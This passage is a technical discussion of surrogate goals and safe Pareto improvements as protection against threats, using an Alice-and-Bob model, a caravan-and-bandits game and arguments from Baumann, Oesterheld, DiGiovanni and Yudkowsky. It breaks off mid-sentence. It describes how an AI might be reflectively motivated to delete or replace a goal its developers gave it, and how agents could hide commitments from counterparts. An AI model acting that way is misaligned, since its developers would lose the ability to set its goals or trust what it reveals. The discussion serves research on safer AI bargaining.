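A surrogate that is equally attractive on average diverts only half the threats. Alice does best with a μ of about 2, since beyond that the added bargaining loss outweighs the benefit of diverting the few threats that remain. If executed threats are much rarer, with p = 0.01, the gains fall to a tenth and the bargaining loss exceeds them in every row. If the harm is much worse, with T = 100, the most generous surrogate in the table becomes the best. The case for surrogate goals is therefore strongest where an executed threat would be catastrophic.

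The formula for the gain is probably too optimistic, because it treats p as independent of which goal Bob prefers to harm. When θO is high, Bob is more likely to carry out a threat against the original goal and less likely to switch to the surrogate. Suppose both payoffs have the same distribution, centred on zero, and Bob follows through whenever his payoff is positive. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the result that the surrogate prevents the original harm in a quarter of refusals, but the correct figure is an eighth.

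Bob may be uncertain too, and able only to estimate how vulnerable each goal is. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) considers this case. In one of its examples, a target of vulnerability x is worth 1 − 1/x to the threatener, so avoiding a target with very low vulnerability matters much more to him than finding one with very high vulnerability. Suppose Bob knows that the original goal has a vulnerability of 10, while the surrogate's is equally likely to be 5 or 20. The surrogate is more vulnerable on average, at 12.5, but is worth only 0.875 to him, compared with 0.9 for the original goal. Alice would have to make the surrogate even more vulnerable to redirect his threat. The size of this problem depends on the threatener, because one who gained disproportionately from very vulnerable targets would be attracted by the same uncertainty.

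### Announcing the goal before adopting it

Bob has to know about the surrogate goal before it can divert his threats, and Alice's reasons for telling him change when she adopts it. Before adopting it, she judges outcomes by her original goals. She would lose 10 if Bob carried out a threat against those goals and nothing if he made a sphere instead, so she wants him to know. After adopting it, she judges by her new goals and would lose 10.1 if he made a sphere. Telling Bob would no longer divert his threats to something she considers harmless, and it would make threatening her slightly easier. It would also expose her to threats from people who can make a sphere but could never have harmed her original goals. Baumann concludes that it is easier to broadcast the change before making it.

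An early announcement is harder to believe, because if Alice never made the change, she could refuse a sphere threat without losing anything she cares about. Bob needs to check that she has made it. If he mistakes a real change for a trick, he will threaten her original goals. Alice still cares about those and responds as she would have without a surrogate goal, so Baumann regards this failure as no worse than not having one.

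Alice's behaviour may not give Bob enough evidence that she cares about spheres. People infer what others care about from what they do, and anyone can see Alice avoiding death every day. A good surrogate goal concerns something that hardly ever happens, so it almost never affects what she does in ordinary life. She could spend resources on preventing spheres to convince observers, but Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the waste would offset some of the benefit. She could reduce the waste by caring about spheres only when someone makes them as part of a threat, but this requires a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade and leaves Bob even less to observe.

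Artificial agents might have better ways to prove what they care about. A developer could give a system its surrogate goal from the start, so that no earlier version would announce the goal and no later one would be tempted to suppress it. A threatener might also verify the goal by accurately simulating the system. Clifton suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. The target could use one to prove that it had the surrogate goal without revealing how it would respond to any particular threat.

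### Whether the changed agent keeps the goal

Once Alice has the surrogate goal, she may no longer want it. AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem when he independently considered a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. He imagines adding a term, W, to an AI that pursues our true values, V. According to W, the worst possible event is a particular string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. An extortionist would then threaten to write the string. W would also protect against a fault that reversed the AI's goals, since the AI would fill the universe with paper bearing the string instead of creating the worst outcome by our own values.

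Yudkowsky argues that this would fail because the combined goal is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with that goal would choose to change it. Nobody would write the string if the AI didn't care about it. The AI can work this out, so it has a reason to leave W out of its successor's goals. An agent's usual reason to guard its goals doesn't apply here, because dropping W makes the string less likely to be written.

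Alice has the same reason to delete the sphere from her goals, but she would gain little if Bob could simply return to his old threat. If he carried it out, she would lose 10 instead of 10.1 by her present goals. She would gain much more by adopting a second surrogate. An executed threat would then harm something that her present goals treat as worthless, so she would avoid the full loss of 10.1.

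After that change, she would have the same reason to make another. Clifton points out that the threatener must prefer threatening each new surrogate to threatening the last, so the target may end up giving away much more than if it had stopped at one. If every new surrogate mattered 1 per cent more to Alice than the previous one, her threshold for refusing would fall from 0.4 to about 0.24 after fifty. The later surrogates would not protect her original goals any further, because the first had already made executed threats harmless to them.

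Yudkowsky considers fixing this by choosing an event that we don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would then not be enough to prevent the event, so the AI would still have some reason to care about it. W would have to be weighted so that the AI spent only a little effort on prevention and didn't neglect everything else. This loses some of the non-interference that made the platinum sphere attractive. He prefers not to give an early AI a complete description of human values, so that it doesn't contain a description of the outcomes we most want to avoid.

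Baumann agrees that the changed agent may want to remove its surrogate goal or protect it with another surrogate, but does not think this defeats the idea. Alice can commit to making no further changes to her goals, for instance by coming to value the new set for its own sake. She has to do this as part of the original change, while she still judges by the goals the surrogate is meant to protect. Baumann admits that it is unclear how to implement such a commitment. Ruling out every later change could backfire if Alice found a good reason for one that had nothing to do with threats.

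He also suggests that some agents could avoid the problem. An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses the best overall policy for every situation it might face, and then follows that policy instead of choosing afresh each time. If the best policy by Alice's original goals is to take sphere threats seriously, she can do so without coming to care about spheres, so she has no new goal to hide, delete or protect.

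## Why the surrogate goal should come before a commitment to resist

Once Alice knows that Bob's threats will involve a platinum sphere rather than her original goals, she has less reason to fear them. If she decides how tough to be while she still judges by her original goals, she can refuse every demand at no apparent risk to anything she values. Bob would then gain nothing by making threats about the sphere, so he would have no reason to spare her original goals. If she adopts the surrogate goal first, she will already fear threats about the sphere when she decides how tough to be.

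### The justification gap

Oesterheld and Conitzer study a general problem of delegation, in which each player in a game sends a representative and trusts its strategic skill. By default, the players tell their representatives to play the original game as well as they can. The players could instead agree to rule out some strategies and to give the representatives goals that differ from the players' own. Such instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if every player does at least as well as under the default, however the representatives play.

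Oesterheld describes a weakness in this reasoning in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and DiGiovanni restates it formally. Call the true game Γ, the game with changed goals Γˢ, and the representatives' way of playing Π. For every Π, and for each player,

payoff from Π(Γˢ) ≥ payoff from Π(Γ).

We can't infer from this how Π(Γˢ) compares with Π(Γ*), where Γ* is the game under some other set of instructions. For example, the players might have told their representatives to refuse all threats.

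In the running example, if Bob has bound himself and Alice concedes half the time, the surrogate goal cuts her average loss from 7 to 2, measured by her original goals. But suppose she could announce that she will refuse every threat, with only a 10 per cent chance that Bob would go ahead anyway. Her average loss would then be only 1. Doing both looks best, since the few threats Bob carried out would hit only the sphere. Alice therefore needs a reason beyond its advantage over the default to choose the surrogate goal over these alternatives.

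DiGiovanni suggests closing Oesterheld's gap by finding a change that improves on any strategy, as renegotiation programs are meant to do. Even if Alice had decided to refuse everything, she could then apply the change to that decision. DiGiovanni separates the gap from another difficulty, which such a change would not remove. Each agent might still decline to adopt the change for fear that the other would bargain harder against anyone who did.

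### Splitting one decision into two

One solution Oesterheld considers is "decision factorization". In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Oesterheld writes that it is important to "first adopt surrogate goals and only then decide whether to make other commitments". Alice first decides whether to add the surrogate goal and leaves everything else open, rather than comparing every combination of goals and commitments at once.

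If she decides on the surrogate goal first, refusing all threats is no longer an alternative to it, because she can still choose to refuse later. She only has to decide whether she would rather face the future with the surrogate goal or without it, so the default is the right comparison. When she later considers refusing, she dislikes the sphere slightly more than the original harm, so she weighs the risks of refusing much as she would have if she had never heard of surrogate goals.

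The argument has four premises:

1. The agent who decides about later commitments has the new goals.
2. That agent minds an executed sphere threat about as much as Alice minded the original harm.
3. Bob can check that Alice has changed her goals and that she had not already committed to refusing.
4. Bob makes whichever threat brings him the most.

DiGiovanni argues for this order in terms of who has a "stake" in the threats. An agent that adopts the surrogate goal before setting its demands will be worse off by its own values when bargaining fails, so it doesn't want to inflate those demands. If it sets the demands first, it has nothing to lose from surrogate threats and lacks this reason for restraint.

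The same reasoning applies to an agent's own demands, as with the two AIs that can each lock in 60 per cent of a resource. Suppose that if both do so, the resource is destroyed and a war starts in which each side loses 100. If the other side locks in its demand with probability b, an AI gets 60(1 − b) − 100b on average by locking in its own, and 40b + 50(1 − b) by waiting. It locks in its demand only if b is below about 0.07. Now suppose a surrogate goal has made the war harmless by the AI's original goals. If the AI still judges by those goals, the term 100b disappears and it locks in its demand whenever b is below 0.2. It will accept three times the risk of war, because it no longer expects the war to hurt anything it cares about. An AI that already has the surrogate goal still counts the loss of 100, so its threshold stays at about 0.07.

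### The order of steps in the running example

To compare the possible orders, suppose that Bob will bind himself to a threat unless he learns in time that Alice has committed to refusing. If she does not commit, she sees that he has bound himself and pays 4. If she does, this usually deters him, but with probability q he learns of her commitment too late and carries out his threat when she refuses. Suppose for now that Bob always knows about the surrogate goal and threatens the sphere whenever Alice has adopted it.

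Without a surrogate goal, Alice commits to refusing if 10q < 4. If she already has one, she commits to refusing if 10.1q < 4. The table shows the results for a low and a high value of q, with Alice's average payoff, by her original goals, listed first.

| Alice's steps | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Considers refusal, no surrogate goal | Refuses: −3, −0.3 | Pays: −4, +4 |
| Goal only | Pays: −4, +4 | Pays: −4, +4 |
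| Goal, then considers refusal | Refuses: 0, −0.285 | Pays: −4, +4 |
| Considers refusal, then adopts a goal she had not foreseen | Refuses: 0, −0.285 | Pays: −4, +4 |
| Refusal, then a goal she had foreseen | Refuses: 0, −0.285 | Refuses: 0, −0.57 |
| Both as one package | Refuses: 0, −0.285 | Refuses: 0, −0.57 |

When q is 0.3, the order of the two steps makes no difference. Refusing is worth the risk even without a surrogate goal, and Alice does better by taking both steps than by taking only one. Adopting a surrogate goal doesn't mean having to give in to threats forever.

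When q is 0.6, the order matters. An Alice who already has the surrogate goal expects to lose 6.06 by refusing, so she prefers to pay 4. An Alice who is still choosing by her original goals counts an executed sphere threat as costing 0. She refuses if

0 × q < 4,

which is true for any q. She would refuse even if she were certain that Bob would make the sphere.

Bob has reason to care about the order because it affects which commitments Alice makes. If she decides how tough to be before she has anything to lose from a sphere, she ends up refusing demands that she would otherwise have met. If two Alices have the same goals and the same commitments, they respond to his threats in the same way, and he has no reason to treat them differently, even if they made their changes in a different order.

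### Why Bob would not cooperate with the package

The figures in the table are for the case where Bob threatens the sphere. In that case, if q is 0.6, Alice should choose the package, because she loses nothing instead of 4. But the package can take away Bob's reason to threaten the sphere.

Suppose Alice uses her original goals to choose a separate response to each kind of threat. She commits to refusing sphere threats at any q, since they don't harm her original goals. She can still lose 10 from threats to those goals, so she keeps the option of paying when q is above 0.4. If q is 0.6, Bob gets 4 by threatening her original goals and loses 0.57 on average by threatening the sphere, so he continues to threaten her original goals. Changing her goals has made Alice no safer because she doesn't meet the condition of concession equivalence, which requires her to concede to both kinds of threat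 equally often.

She could fix this by committing to refuse both kinds of threat. Neither threat would then benefit Bob, and if he has bound himself too late to learn of her refusal, he still slightly prefers to threaten the sphere. But Bob can decide in advance how to treat agents with surrogate goals. If he always accepts the surrogate, every Alice who can adopt both the surrogate goal and this commitment will do so, and when q is 0.6 his average payoff falls from 4 to −0.57.

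Bob could instead threaten the sphere only if Alice can show that she adopted the surrogate goal before committing to refuse. If she adopted the goal and the commitment as a package, he would threaten her original goals, and she would lose 6 units on average. She would do better to adopt the goal alone and give Bob 4 units, so this rule gives her a reason to adopt the surrogate goal first.

Bob may not want to follow the rule when the time comes. If Alice is going to refuse anyway, he loses 1 by harming her original goals instead of 0.95 by harming the sphere, for no extra gain. By backward induction he would choose the sphere, unless he had bound himself to the rule or had a reputation to protect. Suppose Alice thinks that an executed threat would hit her original goals with probability x. When q is 0.6, she expects to lose 6x with the package, so she prefers it to paying unless x is above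 two-thirds. If Bob were certain to carry out his threat, she would prefer it unless x was above 0.4. The argument against refusing both kinds of threat therefore depends on how determined Bob is to enforce the order. If the package refuses only sphere threats, he needs no such determination, because he does better by threatening her original goals.

### When the refusal comes first

If Alice commits to refusing without having thought of a surrogate goal, she decides with 10 units at stake. She therefore commits only if q is below 0.4, as she would if surrogate goals didn't exist. If she later adopts one, Bob is no worse off, and when q is 0.3 his average loss falls from 0.3 to 0.285. He has no cause to object that she lacked a stake when she committed. As far as the argument from stakes goes, DiGiovanni's statement that surrogate goals "arguably" work only before any other bargaining commitment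 is therefore too broad for this case.

The new goal can still leave her worse off, depending on how she worded her commitment. If she bound herself to refuse "all threats", the promise also covers spheres. But if she promised only never to pay to save her life, Bob can threaten her with the sphere instead, which she now fears and is free to pay to prevent. When q is 0.3, this raises her average loss from 3 to 4, and Bob gains 4 instead of losing 0.3.

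She could close this gap by extending her refusal to spheres before she adopts the goal. But spheres would mean nothing to her then, so she would choose to refuse them at any q. If she waits until she has the goal, she is following Oesterheld's order for that part of the decision.

If Alice already expects to adopt the surrogate goal when she commits to refusing, she is in much the same position as if she had adopted both as a package. She expects Bob's threats to be harmless to her by the time he carries them out, so she sees no harm in refusing. The time between the two steps makes no difference if her commitment depended on her plan to adopt the goal.

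Bob can't observe what Alice was expecting, but he may be able to infer it. If q is 0.3, he learns little from her commitment to refuse, because she would have made it either way. If q is 0.6, the commitment would have been reckless without a surrogate goal, so he has reason to suspect that she planned one. He can also consider the timing, since a commitment she made long before she could have heard of surrogate goals is less suspicious than one she made the day before adopting hers. If he can't tell the difference, he may ignore her surrogate goal even if she acted innocently. She can avoid much of this suspicion by adopting the goal first, although Bob may still wonder whether she expected to become tougher afterwards.

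### Who makes the later decisions

Changing Alice's goals doesn't help if someone with her old goals still controls her response. Suppose she has told her bank never to release money to an extortionist. After adopting the sphere goal she may want to pay, but the bank won't let her. A company could create the same problem by giving an AI system a surrogate goal but keeping the final say over payments, since its managers don't mind spheres and would refuse to pay to prevent one. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which bargaining decisions developers would have to leave to successors with surrogate goals.

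When Alice adopts the surrogate goal, she also has to commit to keeping her new goals. Otherwise she might delete the sphere goal or adopt another surrogate. This commitment doesn't give Bob the same reason to object, because it preserves her stake in the sphere and doesn't make her less willing to pay. Adopting the surrogate goal "first" therefore means adopting it before she decides how hard to bargain.

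The argument is harder to apply to updateless agents. If they take sphere threats seriously without changing their goals, as Baumann suggests, no agent with new goals makes a later decision. If an updateless Alice adopts the right policy, it is because she expects that a tougher one would lead Bob to threaten her original goals again, not because she cares about spheres. DiGiovanni treats a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment, so its timing matters too for an agent that isn't already updateless.

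A similar problem arises if Alice only promises to respond to sphere threats as she would to threats against her original goals. This can satisfy concession equivalence, but she would still make every other decision according to her original goals. She could then commit to refusing both kinds of threat, expecting Bob to harm only spheres. Concession equivalence would still hold because she would never concede to either, yet she would be tougher than she would have been without the surrogate. A promise about how she responds to threats therefore needs some restriction on her later commitments. A real change of goals makes this restriction less necessary, because it also changes how she evaluates those commitments.

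### How much she has to care

The new goal restrains Alice only in proportion to the weight she gives it. If she cared about spheres half as much as about the original harm, she would commit to refusing whenever 5q < 4, that is, at any q below 0.8. At a q of 0.6, Bob would do as badly as with the package, even though Alice had adopted the goal first. Oesterheld and colleagues require an agent to care equally about surrogate threats and threats to the person it acts for. This equal weighting matters for the agent's later commitments as well as its response to a particular threat.

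Alice would be more tempted to commit to resistance first in a variant that Baumann describes as turning threats into trade. In this variant, she chooses as her surrogate something that her original goals would welcome. Suppose an executed threat would benefit those goals by 3 units. If she chose her commitments before changing her goals, she would expect to gain 3q by refusing and lose 4 by paying. She would want Bob to carry out his threat, and might even try to provoke one. If she already had the surrogate goal, she would still want to avoid having the threat carried out. Baumann considers this variant attractive but particularly brittle, and it would depend heavily on the order of her decisions.

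### What Bob has to verify

Bob needs evidence that Alice has the new goal and that she made no earlier commitment that would stop her from acting on it. The second is often harder to prove, because Alice can show him a contract, but no single document can prove that no other contract exists.

Alice also has a motive to hide such a contract. A commitment to refuse normally has to be visible to deter threats. But before adopting the surrogate goal, she could benefit from secretly signing a contract that makes it ruinous for her to pay to prevent a sphere. Bob would then threaten to create a sphere, she would refuse, and her original goals would be unharmed. If he knew about the contract, he would threaten her original goals instead.

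Even a slight suspicion can change Bob's mind. Suppose Alice would normally concede to either threat half the time. Bob saves only 0.05 by using the sphere, so he goes back to threatening her original goals if he thinks the chance of a hidden refusal is above about 1 per cent.

AI systems may be able to provide this evidence more easily. In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Oesterheld says that very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI systems, because people can give them any goals and change their source code. Bob could check such a system's code for both the surrogate goal and any rule against paying. But he might not learn from the code about a contract that the system's owner had signed, or about the instructions of another agent that controlled the money.

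DiGiovanni asks whether full delegation to an AI with a surrogate goal could make verification simpler. In some other safe Pareto improvements, each side has to check how the other would have bargained if its counterpart had not taken part. With full delegation, checking the AI's new goal and confirming that nobody else could overrule the AI might be enough. If the AI had the surrogate goal from the start, it also could not have made earlier commitments without it, although its developers could still have made some.

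Bob might not examine Alice. Baumann notes that threateners may infer an individual's goals from what agents of that kind usually care about. A threatener who assumes that everyone values their life and nobody values spheres won't notice that Alice adopted her goals in the right order. Baumann suggests making the goals of AI systems transparent.

Even a fully informed Bob may be unable or unwilling to switch. He might have bound himself to the original threat before Alice adopted the sphere goal, or he might want to hurt her for its own sake. She can't redirect him in either case by delaying her commitment to refuse. The argument applies to a threatener who is still free to choose his target and wants to get something from her.

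### Punishment that falls on the surrogate

Baumann suggests the same order for a separate reason. A commitment never to give in is threatener-hostile, so threateners may punish Alice for making it. If she introduces the surrogate goal before considering such measures, any punishment for them will fall on the surrogate.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that threateners will punish Alice for committing to refuse. If she hasn't yet adopted the sphere goal, they have to harm her original goals, because she doesn't care about spheres. With a punishment of 10 units, her expected loss is 2. If she already has the sphere goal, they can deter her just as well by threatening to make a sphere. Her expected loss is then 2.02 by her new goals and zero by her original ones.

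If Alice considers adopting a package, the threateners' target depends on when they try to influence her. While she is still deciding, only a threat to her original goals can deter her. If they commit at that point to punishing packages and she adopts one anyway, they may harm those goals even though a sphere would now hurt her just as much.

This argument covers a case that the argument from stakes does not. If Alice commits to refusing before she has heard of surrogate goals, Bob has no reason to complain that she inflated her toughness. But threateners may still punish her for refusing, and they can then target only her original goals. She would have been safer if she had adopted the surrogate goal first.

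The surrogate goal has to cover punishments as well as threats. If Alice cares about spheres only when someone makes them as part of a threat, spheres made to punish her for a past commitment, without any demand, might not count. Threateners would then have a reason to harm her original goals. A broader definition could cover retaliation, but Alice would also have to recognise retaliation reliably.

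We don't know how often, if ever, threateners would punish a refusal. They would lose something by doing so, and discouraging other targets from refusing may mostly benefit other threateners. The argument therefore supports adopting the surrogate goal early in case they do retaliate.

### The cost of waiting

While Alice is adopting a surrogate goal and proving that she has it, she has no commitment to refuse. Bob may use this time to commit first, and she then has to pay or risk the original harm.

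Let w be the probability that he does so before she is ready. If he does, she pays 4. If he doesn't, she adopts the goal and then commits to refusing, so any threat he carries out costs her original goals nothing. Waiting therefore costs her 4w on average, compared with 10q if she commits to refusing at once and never adopts a surrogate goal. It is better to wait if

4w < 10q, that is, when w < 2.5q.

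The comparison assumes that q is below about 0.396, so Alice would still refuse after adopting the goal. If q is 0.1, waiting is better as long as Bob has less than a 25 per cent chance of acting first. If q is 0.02, the limit falls to 5 per cent, because when Alice's refusals almost always deter threats, she has little need for a surrogate goal and more to lose by delaying. If she would lose 100 instead of 10 from an executed threat, the limit at a q of 0.02 rises to 50 per cent, because avoiding even a rare execution becomes much more important.

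She can't avoid this choice by committing to refuse now and planning to add the surrogate goal later. Once she has this plan, Bob has reason to think it influenced her commitment.

Alice might benefit from committing to refuse threats only until her surrogate goal was in place, and then letting her new goals determine whether to renew the commitment. This would protect her during the change without settling how tough she would be afterwards. But Bob could wait for the commitment to expire, and she would have to prove that it would expire. If she based the commitment's strength on her original goals while expecting the surrogate goal to protect her, Bob could also object to it.

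Alice could also save time by adopting what Baumann calls an indirect surrogate goal. She would declare that she cares about whatever surrogate she would choose if she could work out all the details. She could do this before finding a suitable sphere or calculating its weight. But Bob can't threaten a goal that nobody has identified. Unless he can work out what she would choose, he may go back to threatening her original goals just when she needs protection.

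The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that attempts to stop AI systems from making hasty commitments could "excessively delay commitments that would actually support SPIs" (safe Pareto improvements). DiGiovanni notes that conflict may break out before anyone has implemented an SPI, and that an agent might lose the chance of one by moving second. Alice therefore has reason to adopt the surrogate goal early, as well as before committing to resist, since every delay leaves her exposed to a threatener who has already made up his mind.

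## What changes when the surrogate goal is foreseen

Alice may know long in advance that she will adopt a surrogate goal. Before then, she makes other decisions that affect how hard she will bargain, such as which lawyer to retain or how to train the software that will handle her affairs. She bases these decisions on her original goals and expects any threat Bob carries out to hit only a platinum sphere. She could therefore adopt the surrogate goal before committing to refuse anything, as decision factorization recommends, and still be tougher than if nobody had thought of surrogate goals.

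DiGiovanni traces this worry to an objection by Kovarik and a comment by Oesterheld. Oesterheld imagines instructing an AI to manage his resources in 20 years' time. He grants that it would be a problem if he trained his AI systems differently until then because he knew he would be using surrogate goals. A game between a merchant and a gang of bandits shows how much such anticipation can matter.

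### The caravan and the bandits

A merchant sends out a caravan with goods worth 10. Food costs the merchant 1, and it costs the bandits 1 unless they leave the caravan alone and forage. If they ambush the caravan and it gives in, the commotion ruins goods worth 2 and the two sides split the remaining 8, so each has 3 left after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides, and each ends with −2. The merchant's payoff comes first in each cell.

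| | Bandits demand | Bandits leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 9, 0 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the bandits demand and the caravan gives in. In others, caravans resist so often that ambushing them is no better than foraging. If the caravan resists with probability r, an ambush brings the bandits 3(1 − r) − 2r = 3 − 5r on average, so this happens once r reaches 0.6. Suppose that caravans customarily give in.

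Now suppose the bandits leave their weapons at home. If the caravan gives in to an unarmed demand, nothing is ruined, and each side gets 5 and pays 1 for food. If it refuses, the bandits can't retaliate, so they gain nothing and still pay for their food.

| | Armed demand | Leave it alone | Unarmed demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to armed demands only | 3, 3 | 9, 0 | 9, −1 |
| Resists | −2, −2 | 9, 0 | 9, −1 |
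| Gives in to any demand | 3, 3 | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

Normally neither side would use the new options. A caravan that gives in to unarmed bandits hands over goods it could have kept. The bandits know this, so they bring their weapons.

A safe Pareto improvement changes both sides' behaviour together. The bandits come unarmed, and the caravan treats their demand exactly as it would have treated an armed one. The unarmed demand corresponds to the platinum sphere. Both sides gain whether the caravan would have given in or resisted. If it would have given in, the payoffs rise from 3 each to 4 each. If it would have resisted, they rise from −2 each to 9 for the merchant and −1 for the bandits.

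### Choosing the caravan's instructions

That comparison takes the caravan's toughness as given, but the merchant chooses it before the caravan leaves. Suppose he always accepts the SPI and decides only whether to tell the caravan to give in or resist. The bandits always ambush, and decide whether to use the SPI. Neither side sees the other's choice.

| | Bandits don't use the SPI | Bandits use the SPI |
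|---|---|---|
| Merchant's instruction: give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Merchant's instruction: resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better with the SPI whatever the merchant has told his caravan, since 4 is more than 3 and −1 is more than −2. The merchant can foresee this, and once he expects unarmed bandits, resisting brings him 9 and giving in only 4. The only equilibrium is therefore "instruct to resist, use the SPI". This raises the merchant's payoff from 3 to 9 and lowers the bandits' from 3 to −1.

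In each row, both sides prefer the right-hand cell to the left-hand one, as an SPI requires. The bandits lose because the SPI gives the merchant a reason to move from the upper row to the lower. The merchant has broken no promise, because his caravan would resist armed bandits too. In the terms used for Alice, the caravan satisfies concession equivalence because it never concedes to anyone.

The merchant doesn't have to intend any of this. He may just keep the caravan leaders who bring home the most, and once bandits come unarmed, those will be the stubborn ones. His records would contain no decision to become tougher.

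### What the bandits can do about it

Bandits who lose 1 on every ambush will soon quit. Suppose they can disband and farm, which is worth 1 to them, and the merchant can give up the route, which is worth 0 to him.

| | Don't use the SPI | Use the SPI | Become farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 1 |
| Instruct to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | 9, 1 |
| Give up the route | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 |

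In equilibrium the caravans resist at least 60 per cent of the time and the bandits take up farming. Few people would mind that, but the same incentives can drive away someone the merchant needs. Suppose that instead of bandits the forest has rangers, who keep it clear of monsters and live off what they collect from caravans. If the rangers leave, a caravan that sets out brings the merchant −1 instead of 9, so he abandons the route. He gets 0 and the rangers get 1, although before anyone thought of the SPI they could each have had 3.

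The result is much the same if nobody calculates, but many merchants and gangs with fixed behaviors meet at random and the more profitable behaviors spread. Gangs that use the SPI spread first. If a share ε of the gangs still come armed, a merchant whose caravans always resist gets 9(1 − ε) − 2ε on average, and one whose caravans always give in gets 4(1 − ε) + 3ε. Resisting is more profitable once more than half the gangs are unarmed.

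In one version of this model, each strategy's share grows in proportion to the exponential of its payoff. If every gang is unarmed and 1 per cent of merchants resist, about 60 per cent will resist in the next round. A different growth rule could change the speed of this shift but not its direction. Tougher bargaining could spread in a similar way among companies that use AI systems to negotiate, because a company that declined to make its systems tougher would lose ground to those that did. Once the bandits have gone, however, merchants who would resist earn no more than those who would give in, so resistance can drift back below 60 per cent and make banditry profitable again.

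If bandits meet the same merchant repeatedly, they can sustain the better outcome by coming unarmed as long as his caravans give in and returning to armed demands if one ever resists. The merchant would gain 5 by resisting once, but would then get 3 instead of 4 on each later trip, so he would be worse off overall after more than five such trips. He must also believe that the bandits would go back to weapons even though doing so leaves them 1 worse off each time.

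If the bandits commit visibly before the merchant gives his instructions, they refuse the SPI. If they commit to coming armed, he tells his caravan to give in and they get 3, whereas if they commit to coming unarmed, he tells it to resist and they get −1. Both sides are then back at 3 each instead of 4. The bandits may keep their weapons even if the merchant has only an imperfect view of their plans. Suppose he expects weapons, and they consider leaving them behind without telling him. They gain 1 if he doesn't find out in time and lose 4 if he does, so they keep their weapons if the chance of his finding out is above 20 per cent.

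### A promise not to become tougher

So far the merchant has promised only to treat an unarmed demand like an armed one, which leaves him free to choose how he treats both. He could make a stronger promise not to take advantage of the SPI. He would work out what his caravan should do if bandits could only come armed, and have it do the same when they come unarmed. Where giving in is the custom, the caravan would give in and each side would get 4. Bandits who have to decide before he gives his instructions should accept only the stronger promise, because the weaker one leaves them with −1 instead of the 3 they could get by coming armed.

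On this view, an agent that toughens itself after deciding to use an SPI is badly designed. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, raises a similar issue. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller sum behind. Once the boxes are filled, the player gains by taking both, but a player who was never going to take both will usually end up with more money. Similarly, the merchant is better off being someone who won't exploit unarmed bandits, if the bandits can tell.

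Whether the merchant will make the promise depends on which of three decisions comes first: whether he becomes tougher, whether he commits to treating unarmed demands like armed ones, and whether the bandits come unarmed. If he decides on his toughness first, he tells the caravan to resist and then makes the weaker promise. The bandits come unarmed because that is their best remaining option. If the bandits decide first, they foresee this and keep their weapons, so he has no reason to become tougher. But each side may believe that it decides first, since the order that matters between agents that predict each other may be the order of their reasoning. In that case, the merchant tells his caravan to resist, the bandits come armed, and both get −2, which is the outcome the SPI was supposed to remove.

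The stronger promise is also hard to interpret. It refers to what the merchant would have done in a world without unarmed demands. Once such demands have been common for years, that world may have had such a different history that the question has no clear answer. The payoffs don't settle it either, because the original game has an equilibrium in which caravans give in and others in which they mostly resist. A merchant who wants to resist can therefore say that he would have lived under a custom of resistance.

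A reputation for keeping the stronger promise could leave this merchant better off than his rivals, because bandits would come unarmed to him and armed to them. Each merchant gets 9 from an undisturbed trip. In an ambush, he would lose 5 of that and a rival would lose 6, so he would do better than his rivals unless the bandits ambushed him more than 1.2 times as often. That is a real danger, since the bandits get 4 from ambushing him and only 3 from ambushing anyone else.

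To earn that reputation, he has to show the bandits both that he uses the SPI and that his caravans are no readier to resist than they would have been if nobody had invented it. A merchant, or a company whose staff and methods change constantly, can hardly prove the second point. The promise is more plausible from a single very capable AI system that controls its own later decisions.

The merchant could also let his caravan resist and pay the bandits afterwards. A payment between 4 and 6 would leave both sides at least as well off as before the SPI, and a payment of 5 would give them 4 each. But he would still be giving in, and the bandits would have to trust him to pay.

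### Leaving no decisions in between

The objection depends on a delay between foreseeing the surrogate goal and adopting it. If Alice changes her goals as soon as she thinks of doing so, her new goals guide every later decision, and she has no time to toughen herself in anticipation. The objection also doesn't apply if the SPI covers one self-contained dispute and the people involved did nothing beforehand to prepare for it.

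Delegation can have this effect even when the person who delegates keeps the old goals. Suppose the merchant and the bandits each send a lawyer to settle what happens on the road. They sign a contract to pay the lawyers only in proportion to the payoffs of the armed game, although the bandits will come unarmed. Even if the lawyers know there will be no weapons, each earns the most by bargaining as if there were.

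If the merchant's lawyer receives 10 per cent of these payoffs and bears the same share of any loss, he earns 0.3 by giving in to a firm demand and loses 0.2 by resisting. The merchant would get 4 if the lawyer gave in and 9 if he resisted, before the fee. So the lawyer has a reason to give in even if the merchant begs him never to. A bonus of a little over 0.5 would change the lawyer's mind, and the merchant would gladly pay it to gain 5. The contract therefore has to rule out any payment to the lawyer other than his share, and someone has to enforce it.

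The merchant also chooses which lawyer to send. In the armed game, he loses 5 if his lawyer resists a firm demand. Under the SPI, he gains 5 from the same resistance. If he hires someone for this dispute alone, he will look for the most stubborn lawyer he can find, so the foresight that the contract was meant to exclude will influence his choice. He can't do this if he sends the lawyer he always uses, or if he can't tell which lawyers are stubborn. It's debatable how well people can judge stubbornness, and they may be better at it than they realise. The market may also have already favoured stubborn lawyers for other reasons.

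Alice is in the merchant's position if she builds an AI with a surrogate goal and lets it bargain for her. The AI dislikes spheres and will weigh Bob's threats accordingly. Alice, who doesn't dislike spheres herself, decides how patient, proud or stubborn the AI will be.

### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

Bob needs a test for whether an SPI has made Alice bargain harder. DiGiovanni proposes two, and compares the problem to moral hazard, in which people with insurance take more risks. The SPI itself may not change anyone's demands, but people may start with higher demands because they expect conflict to do little harm.

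Let p be the strategy to which Alice applies the SPI, and f(p) the strategy that results. Both tests require demand preservation, which means that f(p) makes the same demands as p. They differ in what else they require of p:

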